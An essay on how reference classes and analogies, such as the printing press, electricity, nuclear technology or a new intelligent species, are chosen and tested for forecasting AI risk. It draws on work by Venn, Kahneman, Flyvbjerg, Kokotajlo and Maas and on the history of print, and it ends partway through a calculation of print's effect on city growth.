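# Is AI Like Earlier Media Technologies or Something New? Choosing and Testing Reference Classes for AI Risk

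## Reference classes and the two rival comparisons for AI

People who try to estimate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have no earlier AI to study, so they often compare it with something older. Two of these comparisons lead to very different expectations. The printing press spread falsehoods as well as learning, ruined some trades and contributed to religious conflict, but societies absorbed it over several generations. Someone who compares AI with the printing press therefore expects a long, uneven disturbance that people will survive and partly learn to manage. Others compare AI with a new intelligent species and think of what humans did to other animals. Humans took over most of the habitable land because they could plan and cooperate better, usually without wishing the other animals any harm. People who make this comparison fear that humans could permanently lose control of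 their future to AI systems.

The two sides may agree on every fact about present-day systems, including what they can do, how companies train them, and how fast they improve. They disagree about which past cases AI resembles in the ways that matter. Philosophers and psychologists studied this kind of disagreement long before it arose over AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases used to predict the outcome of a new one. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 40 of 100 comparable projects failed, the base rate of failure is 40%. An *analogy* compares the new case with one or a few past cases, usually without counting outcomes. Comparing AI with the printing press alone is therefore an analogy. "New communication technologies since 1450" could be a reference class if someone listed the members and recorded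 what followed each of them.

There are also two names for ways of forecasting. Someone who takes the *inside view* reasons about the details and causes of the case itself. Someone who takes the *outside view*, in the original sense of the phrase, ignores those details and forecasts from a reference class. (People have since stretched the phrase to cover other things, such as giving weight to what other thinkers have concluded, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes.)

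### One case, many classes

Every outside view begins with the choice of a reference class, and the English logician John Venn saw in the nineteenth century that this choice has no obvious answer. He imagined an insurer who wants to know whether John Smith, a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer, will live another year. In Venn's made-up but plausible figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

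Venn thought the difficulty was mild when the classes are nested, as men are within mammals and mammals within animals. Members of a narrower class resemble Smith more closely, but a wider class offers more cases to count. The forecaster starts with a narrow class and widens it until the loss of resemblance would outweigh the benefit of more cases.

The trouble becomes serious when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn's example was the island of Madeira, where doctors sent patients for the climate. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). If John Smith is now a consumptive Englishman, the two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

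The two statistics don't settle whether Smith should go to Madeira. Suppose 10,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have moved there, and 100 people belong to both groups. Then 1,000 of the English escaped harm, and 100 of the consumptives did not benefit. The 100 consumptive English might all be among the 1,000 who escaped harm, in which case Smith should go, or they might be the 100 consumptives who did not benefit, in which case he should stay home. Both statistics are true in either case.

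Venn's practical answer was that Smith should follow the figures for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But Venn admitted that this reason comes from outside the statistics. It is a judgement about causes, which a forecaster who takes the outside view hopes to avoid.

In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works reasonably well for nested classes. It doesn't settle Smith's case in Madeira, because neither "English" nor "consumptive" falls within the other, and nobody has figures for people who are both. In such cases, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and gathering data on the overlap.

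A deeper fault of the rule is that narrowing has no natural stopping point. Each further detail about Smith makes the class more like him but also smaller, until it contains only Smith, whose fate we want to predict. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe the same problem using a life insurer's customer called Alice. If the insurer looks for past customers identical to Alice in every way, it will find none. It has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose them, which give different death rates.

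The *reference class problem* is that one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which to use. AI belongs to the class of communication technologies, to the narrower class of those that run on computer networks, and to the still narrower class of those that also compose their own messages, which has almost no earlier members. It may also belong to classes that cut across these, such as things that pursue goals. Without a rule for choosing, each side can keep answering the other's class with the one it prefers, an exchange that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named "reference class tennis".

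Some reference classes are better than others. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club, a social club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few members were, so a forecast from race alone might have had some statistical support. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and anyone who knows how clubs work knows that uniforms identify the staff, so a look at Franklin's clothes would have put him in a far better reference class. The AI dispute is harder because people disagree about which of AI's features should determine its reference class, as the uniform did at the club.

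A reader might suspect that the problem afflicts only those who define probability as a frequency, and that people who treat it as a degree of belief can ignore it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that they cannot. He went through the main rival accounts of probability:

- On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an outcome occurs. Someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities into cases, and different divisions give different answers.
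- On the logical account, it is the degree to which evidence supports a statement, so the answer shifts with the evidence and the language in which one describes it.
- On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Here the choice concerns which features belong to the set-up.
- On the subjectivist account, it is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, the believer still has to pick a frequency.

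Some versions of these accounts do escape the reference class problem. For example, a subjectivist can allow any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek called such versions "no-theory" theories because they leave it obscure why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. Almost every published probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. A forecaster who calls a 5% estimate "just my credence" avoids the reference class problem, but gives up the claim that others have reason to share the estimate.

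Hájek also split the problem in two, and thought he could dispose of one half. He argued that Smith has no single probability of surviving, only one given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and that these do not conflict. The other half is practical, because Smith must still decide which probability to act on. Similarly, a low probability of disaster for new media and a high one for encounters with a more capable species could both be right, and a government would still have to know which one to plan for.

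### Evidence for the outside view

Despite all this, the outside view earned its reputation because people who forecast from the details of their own plans are so often wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the best-known example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s, he led a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished, and he could recall none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. His own guess had been as optimistic as the others because,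 until then, he had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one.

The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He concludes only that a forecaster should start from a *baseline prediction*, the one to make when one knows only which category a case belongs to, and then adjust it for what is special about the case, provided the forecaster has chosen the class properly. In an earlier version of the story, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, nobody in the room questioned whether the other curriculum teams were relevant, and they simply carried on. People who argue about AI, by contrast, mostly disagree about whether the class is relevant.

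That earlier version comes from a 1993 article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which generalized the point. The article argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. They anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, which makes them too optimistic.

Experiments support this. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. When asked for a date assuming everything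 went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave. Although the predictions were far too early, students who expected to take longer did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77).

In another of their studies, the researchers had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish assignments. About 74% of the thoughts concerned the future, mostly plans for getting the work done, and 7% concerned past experience. People also discounted the past delays they did remember, attributing their own to temporary and special circumstances more than they did other people's. People easily find reasons to treat a case as special, whether or not those reasons are sound, which should worry anyone whose argument for high or low AI risk rests on the claim that AI is unlike everything before it.

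In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested how much a reference class can correct people's predictions. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish, with no special instructions. A second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. A third group did the same, but also had to work out what their record implied for this assignment.

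| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled and applied them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past did not by itself make any real difference to students' predictions. Applying it to the prediction removed the optimism, but the typical prediction missed by as much as before. Predictions that had been too early on average now erred equally in both directions. This kind of outside view corrects the average of many forecasts but may do little to improve a single forecast.

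Another reason to be careful in applying these results to AI is that the students were predicting their own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, the observers made more use of past experience and erred the other way, overestimating how long the work would take. Most people who forecast the effects of AI are observers, though the companies that build it are not. The experiments therefore give good reason to distrust a developer's schedule, but little evidence about whether an outsider fears catastrophe too much or too little.

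The largest practical use of the outside view is in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of very large projects, compared the budgets of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with their final costs. His data covered 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels (*From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, 2013). *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports average cost overruns, adjusted for inflation, of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads.

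Flyvbjerg used such records to develop *reference class forecasting*, which predicts a case from the recorded outcomes of many similar cases. Planners choose a class of finished projects and plot how far each one overran its budget. They then decide how large a risk of overspending they will accept, and read from the plot how much to add to the budget. A railway estimated to cost £1 billion would need a budget of £1.45 billion to allow for the average overrun, and more if its backers wanted to be fairly sure of not exceeding it. Planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and later applied it to Crossrail, a £16 billion railway in London, as Flyvbjerg reports in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). The American Planning Association has endorsed it, and planners in Denmark, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Switzerland have used it too. Kahneman called the use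 of such forecasts the "single most important piece of advice" for making predictions more accurate.

The theses, the curricula and the railways are alike in three ways. Each class had many members, or at least several that an expert could remember well. The members shared the features that drive the result: a team draws up a plan, unforeseen problems arise, and the work drags on. And each class had one kind of outcome, which anyone could measure in days or money. Choosing the class still took skill. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as both art and science, and finding good past projects with valid data as the hardest part of the method.

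The classes on offer for AI meet these conditions badly. Only a handful of technologies have changed communication as much as print did, and no other species has built a civilisation that humans could study. The members of either class differ from one another in nearly every respect. Their effects include literacy, wars, lost trades and extinctions, which nobody can measure on a single scale as Flyvbjerg could measure costs. Flyvbjerg acknowledges in *Survival of the Unfittest* that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply here, because human extinction would be unprecedented and AI is new and unfamiliar.

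### Many predictions and a single one

Venn explained how insurance companies have stayed in business for centuries despite the reference class problem. An insurer could charge John Smith either the rate for English people in Madeira or the rate for consumptives. Either would work in the long run, because each rate already averages over everything the insurer does not know about its customers, and the insurer only needs to be right on average across thousands of people like Smith. The averages would stop being accurate if consumptive English people noticed which rate was cheaper and all applied for it.

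Roth and Tolbert turned this old observation into a theorem. They consider a hospital that uses a statistical model to give each patient a probability of returning within twelve weeks. They show that if two hospitals with the same data have models that fit equally well, the models cannot keep disagreeing about a great many patients, even though each probability is open to the reference class problem.

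Their test of a model is its consistency with reference classes. Write *f*(*e*) for the probability that a model gives to patient *e*, and let *F*(*e*) be 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. The model is consistent with a class *S*, to within a small margin ε, if its average prediction over the patients in *S* is within ε of the share who actually returned:

|average of *f*(*e*) over *S* − average of *F*(*e*) over *S*| ≤ ε

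Now take two models that both pass this test, with a margin of ε/2, on every class anyone has thought to check, and yet differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of patients. The disagreement itself supplies a new class to check:

1. Collect the patients on whom the models differ by more than ε, and divide them into those for whom model A gives the higher number and those for whom model B does. At least one of these two groups contains a fraction ε/2 or more of all patients.
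2. Within that group the average predictions of A and B are more than ε apart. Whatever share of the group really returned, it must lie more than ε/2 away from at least one of the two averages. The data therefore refute at least one model.
3. Correct the refuted model on that group. The correction lowers its average squared error by an amount of the order of ε³.
4. Repeat. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process ends after a number of rounds of the order of 1/ε³, with two models that agree closely on nearly everyone.

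Suppose model A gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning and model B gives each of them 50%. The hospital waits twelve weeks and counts how many return. If 500 do, A was wrong; if 300 do, B was wrong; if 400 do, both need correcting. Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting two fairly good models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients, with 95% confidence in the result, takes only about 800 rounds of correction and fewer than 34,000 patient records. The models become more accurate at every step, so neither hospital has a reason to refuse the corrections.

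None of this helps with a single patient. If A's estimate is 30% and B's is 50%, and the patient comes back, the outcome is compatible with both. Roth and Tolbert state that their procedure cannot solve the individual problem, in which two incompatible estimates can remain equally well justified.

Whether AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is a question about a single case. Someone who starts from the printing press may put the probability at 1%, and someone who starts from a new species may put it at 50%. We can't check these estimates by counting disasters across a thousand worlds that developed AI. Even the actual outcome would do little to settle which estimate was better, since a safe outcome is quite possible under both. The theorem holds for the many smaller questions about AI that repeat, such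 as how often a medical model misjudges a patient or how long companies take to adopt a new tool. It doesn't help with the probability of existential catastrophe, which is where the two sides differ most.

A forecaster with a single case can still argue about causes, as Venn did with Smith's lungs. Roth and Tolbert accept that a theory of how the world works can justify choosing one reference class over another, but they add that the theory itself needs testing against data. Someone who favours comparing AI to the printing press therefore has to show that the danger depends mainly on what AI shares with print, such as cheap copying and the slow adjustment of institutions. Someone who favours comparing it to a new species has to show that the danger depends on AI systems pursuing their own goals more capably than people can.

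## Stating the question and naming the method

We need to decide what we want to know about AI, and by when, before we can say what it is like. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology and finds that their consequences are similar, since both can fail irreversibly. They differ in how fast they spread. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Nuclear history may therefore help us judge how bad an AI accident could be, but it would mislead us about how quickly AI will reach new users.

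### Fixing the outcome and the date

People often fail to notice that they are answering different questions. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky recommends having everyone describe what they mean without using the disputed word. Suppose Albert says that something makes a sound and Barry denies it. If Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means the experience of hearing, they disagree only about a word. People can also seem to agree while meaning different things. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say that AI will arrive within thirty years, and would be pleased with their consensus as long as nobody asked them what exactly would arrive.

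In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how the milestone was defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put such machines to work. A survey one year earlier had put these dates at 2060 and 2164. Even for a single definition, answers shifted by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question was framed, for example whether researchers gave the probability of reaching a milestone by a certain year or the year by which they expected a certain probability of reaching it.

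Better definitions would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

The answer also depends on the date. Someone who asked in 1470 what printing had done to public knowledge would have found little to report, but by 1600 they would have found a lot. The table below assigns a date to each of four questions about AI and shows whether print, electricity or a new species offers past cases from which to forecast.

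| Question about AI | Print | Electricity | New species |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of firms will use it every day by 2035? | Usable: presses spread from town to town at known dates | Usable: figures exist for homes and factories with power | Empty: no society has adopted a rival intelligent species |
| Will the public be better informed in 2040 than now? | Usable, though the effects took generations | Weak: electricity powered the telegraph and radio, but has no content of its own | Empty |
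| Will a smaller share of adults have paid work in 2040? | Weak: print mainly affected a few trades, such as copying | Usable: electricity changed work across the economy | Empty |
| Will humans be extinct by 2100? | Empty: no plausible route to extinction | Empty, for the same reason | Many cases of humans wiping out other species, but none with humans as the weaker side |

A cell is usable if someone could measure the outcome in several past cases. Print has several such cases if each town or country counts as one. But those cases all involve the same technology, so they are better evidence of how adoption varies between places than of how a different technology would fare.

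Comparing AI to a new species provides relevant cases only for the question about extinction, for which print and electricity provide none. Print and electricity did not cause an extinction, but they had no way of doing so, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might have one. Someone can therefore consistently forecast the adoption of AI from the history of electricity and think the fate of other species is the better guide to the danger of extinction. Two people who seem to disagree about what AI "really" is may have different questions in mind.

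### What people mean by "outside view"

A forecaster who has defined the question still has to say how they reached the answer, and "I took the outside view" is a poor description. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He had heard someone argue that only the outside view can help us understand an AGI takeoff, because nobody has ever seen one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, and a takeoff is a rapid rise in its abilities.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since a reference class is more useful when it has more past cases.

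From his memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed what people had come to mean by "outside view":

- *Reference class forecasting*, the original meaning.
- *Trend extrapolation*, such as extending the growth of the world economy to estimate when AGI will arrive.
- *Mixing methods*, or averaging the answers of several methods with weights chosen by intuition.
- *Bias correction*, such as expecting AGI later than one otherwise would because one's own community attracts people who expect it soon.
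- *Deference to the many*, such as adopting the result of an expert survey or the view implied by market prices.
- *The anti-weirdness heuristic*, or doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction.
- *Priors*, or calling an event unlikely from the start, sometimes on raw intuition.

His similar list for "inside view" included detailed causal models, specialist knowledge, trust in a few chosen people, and intuitions formed by imagining the future in detail. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines was on both lists, because some people called it an outside view and others an inside view.

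Kokotajlo's main objection is that people extend the good reputation of reference class forecasting to everything else on the list. For instance, experiments on the planning fallacy support using the record of similar tasks to correct optimistic schedules. In Kokotajlo's example, someone notices a bias towards one answer and moves their estimate away from it "in accordance with the outside view", but they decide how far to move it by intuition and ignore other biases that may push the opposite way. The experiments don't support that procedure. Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class.

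Two methods both called the "outside view" can also contradict each other. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, contains an example, though it doesn't point out the contradiction. Leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that trend continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, close to today's world economic output. But every earlier technology sector that grew fast eventually levelled off. Extrapolating the trend therefore predicts that AI will make up most of the economy within about six years, while the reference class of fast-growing sectors predicts a plateau. The forecasters give the revenue trend some weight but rely more on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo notes there that some would call this model "inside-viewy", a term he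 still dislikes.

Kokotajlo's remedy was to stop using both phrases and name the method instead, whether a reference class, an analogy, a trend, a model, deference, intuition or a wild guess. He thought that each method has its place. His sample sentence for "analogy" comes from someone torn between seeing AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, so he did not consider either comparison a reference class. Yudkowsky, replying to the post, suggested a test for distinguishing an analogy from a reference class. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy. AI clearly fails this test for a class made up of print, radio and television if one thinks its ability to pursue goals matters, but someone who thinks that only its effect on the flow of information matters could argue that it passes.

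Kokotajlo's post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where a user later reviewed it as well written but too absolute. The reviewer thought that many of the listed uses were legitimate, and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer argued that Yudkowsky's technique was meant to help people remember why they formed a concept, after which they could go back to using the word. The reviewer had also found that the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse, and suggested that people instead consider saying something more specific and ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder rule very sensible but stood by his own, because other people had told him that the slogan helped.

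Both sides relied on their memories of conversations, so there is little evidence about which rule works better in practice. One good reason to keep the phrase, offered by another commenter, is that it distinguishes arguments based on patterns in past events from arguments about mechanisms. Used this way, it doesn't imply that an argument has scientific support. The milder rule is enough for judging claims about AI risk, provided people follow it when it matters. Anyone who defends a low probability of catastrophe as "the outside view" should be able to name the past cases it is based on, or admit that the estimate came from somewhere else.

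### Is "technology" a reference class?

Some people explicitly use technology as a whole as their reference class. They argue that new technologies have mostly made life better, so AI probably will too. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to this argument in *The "technology" bucket error* (2023). A bucket error is treating separate things as one. The standard example is a child who believes that writers never misspell words, and so can't admit to a misspelling without giving up the hope of becoming a writer.

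Elmore grants that technologies tend to extend what people can do, but she sees no useful pattern of good or harm in a category that includes fire, ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors. She adds that optimists make the record look better by forgetting weapons. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons with little harm to the world's progress. AI could be called a weapon as accurately as a technology, or an alien mind once it reaches AGI, and each label would lead to a different prediction. Elmore would still use reference classes for narrower questions, such as predicting the capabilities of new AI models from those of earlier ones.

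Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* makes a similar argument but gives technology more credit. It accepts that technological progress has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but denies that every invention must therefore be good. For example, the illegal drug trade has become much better at making and distributing fentanyl, and hardly anyone thinks this is good.

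In the comments on Elmore's post, Matthew Barnett agreed that nobody can predict what AI will do just from the fact that it is a technology. But he thought "technological progress is good" was a reasonable default as long as strong enough evidence could override it. He compared it to "lying is bad", a rule with exceptions that still reminds people to demand a good reason before they lie. He also suspected that most people are too pessimistic about new technology, which would make the default a useful corrective. When Elmore asked why he didn't already consider AI an exception, Barnett replied that he had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe.

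Elmore is right that the class is mixed, but a mixed class can still be useful. Insurers, for example, set accurate average rates for very mixed populations. If someone had listed 1,000 technologies and found that 950 did more good than harm, 95% would be a sensible starting estimate of the chance that a new technology would too, provided nobody knew anything else about it. But nobody in the exchange had such a list, and the count would depend on whether "the computer" is one entry or thousands. People also know a great deal about AI besides the fact that it is a technology, just as anyone at the Cosmos Club could see who was wearing a uniform.

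Barnett's default is more reasonable as a starting point for asking whether AI will do more good than harm, but it gives almost no guidance on how likely extinction is, which is Elmore's concern. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, pointed out that someone might expect a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a wonderful future. AI would then fit the rule that technology is usually good, but the risk could still be unacceptable. Barnett agreed that the existential risk was far too high and said he supported careful regulation.

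A longer record would not help much with extinction either. People sometimes told Elmore that the world has never ended. She answered that it has ended for most species, and that if it had ended for humans, nobody would be here to mention it. Anyone looking back will find that humanity has survived every technology so far, however dangerous they were. To override or defend the default, people have to argue about causes, including the business incentives Barnett mentioned.

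### How comparisons shape regulation

A comparison can influence policy even if nobody uses it to make a forecast. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 descriptions of AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, together with the policy questions that each brings to the fore. He sorted them into five categories:

- *Essence*, or what AI is. If it is an information technology, policymakers think about communication, economies of scale and the balance of power.
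- *Operation*, or how AI works. People who call it "autocomplete on steroids" stress its biases and lack of real understanding.
- *Relation*, or how people stand towards AI. If it is humanity's evolutionary successor, the questions concern the long course of history and what humans owe to what comes after them.
- *Function*, or what people use AI for. If it is the new electricity, attention turns to its uses across the economy and its effects on inequality.
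- *Impact*, or AI's side effects. If it pollutes society, regulators worry about the quality of information online.

Print is not on the list, though "information technology" is close. So the comparisons with print, electricity and a new species fall into three categories, which is another reason they do not always compete.

Maas traces the influence of such comparisons from the invention of a technology to the courts. The comparisons affect which ideas attract engineers and investors, which academic fields study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame those problems, and how judges apply old laws. For instance, if officials regard an AI system as a product, they will use product safety law. They may then overlook risks that arise while a company is still developing the system, and harms to fundamental rights that don't look like harms to consumers.

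In American law, the choice of comparison could also determine who pays for the damage a chatbot causes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court treats a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may get some of this protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker could be liable for that content, which Maas thinks would make many chatbots much less profitable.

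*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares AI to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People who see AI as a tool propose holding people liable after harm occurs and writing separate rules for each industry. Those who see it as an actor notice outcomes that no single person caused, which these approaches handle badly.

It is hard to tell how strong these effects are, because most of the evidence is case histories. For example, the US military calls the internet "cyberspace". Treating it as a domain of war, like land or sea, helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command, but nobody knows what the military would have done with a different word. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a virus favoured policies modelled on public health more often, but most of them still preferred law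 and order.

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports that Maas thinks regulators and courts probably cannot avoid comparing AI with older technologies. He suggests asking which features of AI a comparison highlights, which it hides, what other comparisons were available, and what each would mean for regulation. He does not look for the one correct comparison.

How closely AI must resemble an older technology depends on the purpose of the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works compare AI to different parts of that history, including the race to build the bomb, safety rules for power stations and arms control treaties. Many authors used the comparison to borrow concepts, learn from failures or make ambitious proposals seem thinkable. One such failure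 was the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A diplomat can learn from this that rivals will distrust an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead, even if AI has little else in common with the bomb. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe from nuclear history requires a much closer resemblance, because the two technologies would have to share the causes of disaster.

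## What happened after print, radio, television and social media

People who compare AI with the printing press are usually thinking of new communication media in general, including writing, print, the telegraph, the telephone, film, radio, television and social media. Scholars have studied print and television far more than the telephone, perhaps because the telephone's effects were less dramatic. Anyone who builds the reference class from print, radio, television and social media, which have the best evidence, will therefore probably overstate how much a typical new medium changes.

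A forecast from this class also depends on whether a medium's effects come from its own properties or from the people who control it and the institutions around it. If they come from its properties, a forecaster can study those and expect similar results wherever the medium spreads. Otherwise, the past is a guide only where the people and institutions are similar too.

### Media ecology

Media ecologists take the first view. They study how a medium changes a society, apart from the content it carries. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis laid the foundations of the field in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951), where he sorted media by whether they are durable or easy to transport. Stone, clay and parchment last but are hard to move or produce in quantity, and Innis thought that societies relying on them tend to preserve traditions and give power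 to priests. Papyrus and paper are light and plentiful, which helps officials govern distant provinces. In his account, Rome used Egyptian papyrus to administer its empire, while the medieval Church preserved its learning on parchment. Innis believed that a stable civilization needs both kinds of media. He worried that newspapers and radio had helped the West communicate over long distances but weakened its memory of the past.

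Marshall McLuhan, a professor of English in Toronto, argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that the important effects of a medium come from its form rather than its content. His clearest example was electric light, which has no content. Whether people use it for surgery or night baseball, it changes society by letting them carry on after dark.

Walter Ong, a former student of McLuhan's, applied the idea to thought in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). He argued that people without writing have to repeat what they know or lose it, so they store knowledge in proverbs, rhythms and stories. Writing frees them from this work and lets them make lists, define terms and analyse an argument at leisure. Ong relied partly on interviews conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria showed peasants pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked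 which one didn't belong. Those who could read tended to choose the log, because the others are tools. Those who couldn't often said all four belonged together, because a saw is no use without something to cut.

But the literate people Luria studied had also been to school, so schooling might explain the difference. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy and schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it outside school. Those who could read Vai but had never attended school did no better at abstract reasoning in general than those who couldn't read, while schooling made a clearer difference. This counts against Ong's strongest claim, since how people used writing seems to have mattered more than writing itself.

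Neil Postman, an American critic who popularised the term "media ecology", used "ecology" to mean that a new medium changes a whole society, as a drop of red dye colours all the water in a glass. He argued that fifty years after Gutenberg, Europe was a different Europe rather than the old one with presses added. That date was probably too early. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counted 1,811 historic towns and cities in the countries that adopted printing, and only 205 of them had a press by 1500. Even among Europe's hundred largest cities, 40 had none.

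Postman's claim is hard to test even with a better date. If a medium changes the whole environment, it also affects people who never use it, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare with its users. This problem applies to all the measurements below.

### Whether print made knowledge reliable

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the power of print in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text, so learning tended to decay. A printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies, collect corrections from readers and improve the next edition. An astronomer such as Tycho Brahe could compare rival tables of the planets without travelling from library to library. A fire or a war was also less likely to destroy a work when there were copies in many places. Eisenstein thought these changes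 helped make modern science possible. Print also spread Martin Luther's criticisms of the Church faster than its officials could suppress them, and made the resulting divisions permanent.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books had no such natural reliability. Readers often could not tell whether a book was genuine. Within months of Galileo publishing his telescope discoveries in 1610, a Frankfurt printer issued an unauthorised edition with crude copies of his pictures of the moon. In 1712, Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published John Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes, and Flamsteed later obtained most of the copies and burned them. In Johns's account, people had to build trust in print. London's booksellers kept a register of who owned which title, the Royal Society vouched for the work it published, and readers learned which printers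 to avoid.

A defender of Eisenstein can rightly answer that print should be compared with hand copying, and that even careless printing produced more uniform books. But much of Johns's point still holds. Printing multiplied forgeries as easily as star tables, and people took well over a century to develop reliable ways of telling them apart. If Johns is right, anyone who expects AI to do for knowledge what print did needs to explain who will do the work that booksellers and the Royal Society did for print.

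### Print and the growth of cities

*What is an Incunabulum?* estimates that printers produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million in the next century. Economists looked for an effect of print in national figures for productivity or income per head and found none. Dittmar compared cities instead, using their populations as a sign of prosperity. Cities that had adopted the press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than those that had not, although they had grown no faster in the century before.

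Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to grow. To rule this out, Dittmar needed a factor that affected which cities got presses but had no other influence on their growth. He chose distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Casting metal type required a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, which Gutenberg's circle kept secret, and nobody is known to have published full instructions before 1540. The technique therefore spread through printers trained in Mainz, and nearby cities tended to get it first. Distance from Mainz had no significant relation to a city's growth before printing, its size in 1500 or whether it had a university.

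The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Cities farther from Mainz were less likely to have a press by 1500. The probability fell by about 0.06 for each unit of distance on a logarithmic scale (a unit means 2.7 times as far).
2. They also grew less between 1500 and 1600, by about 0.03 for each unit. Growth here is the natural logarithm of the population in 1600 divided by that in 1500.
3. If distance affected growth only through presses, the effect of a press is the second number divided by the first:

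effect of a press = 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5

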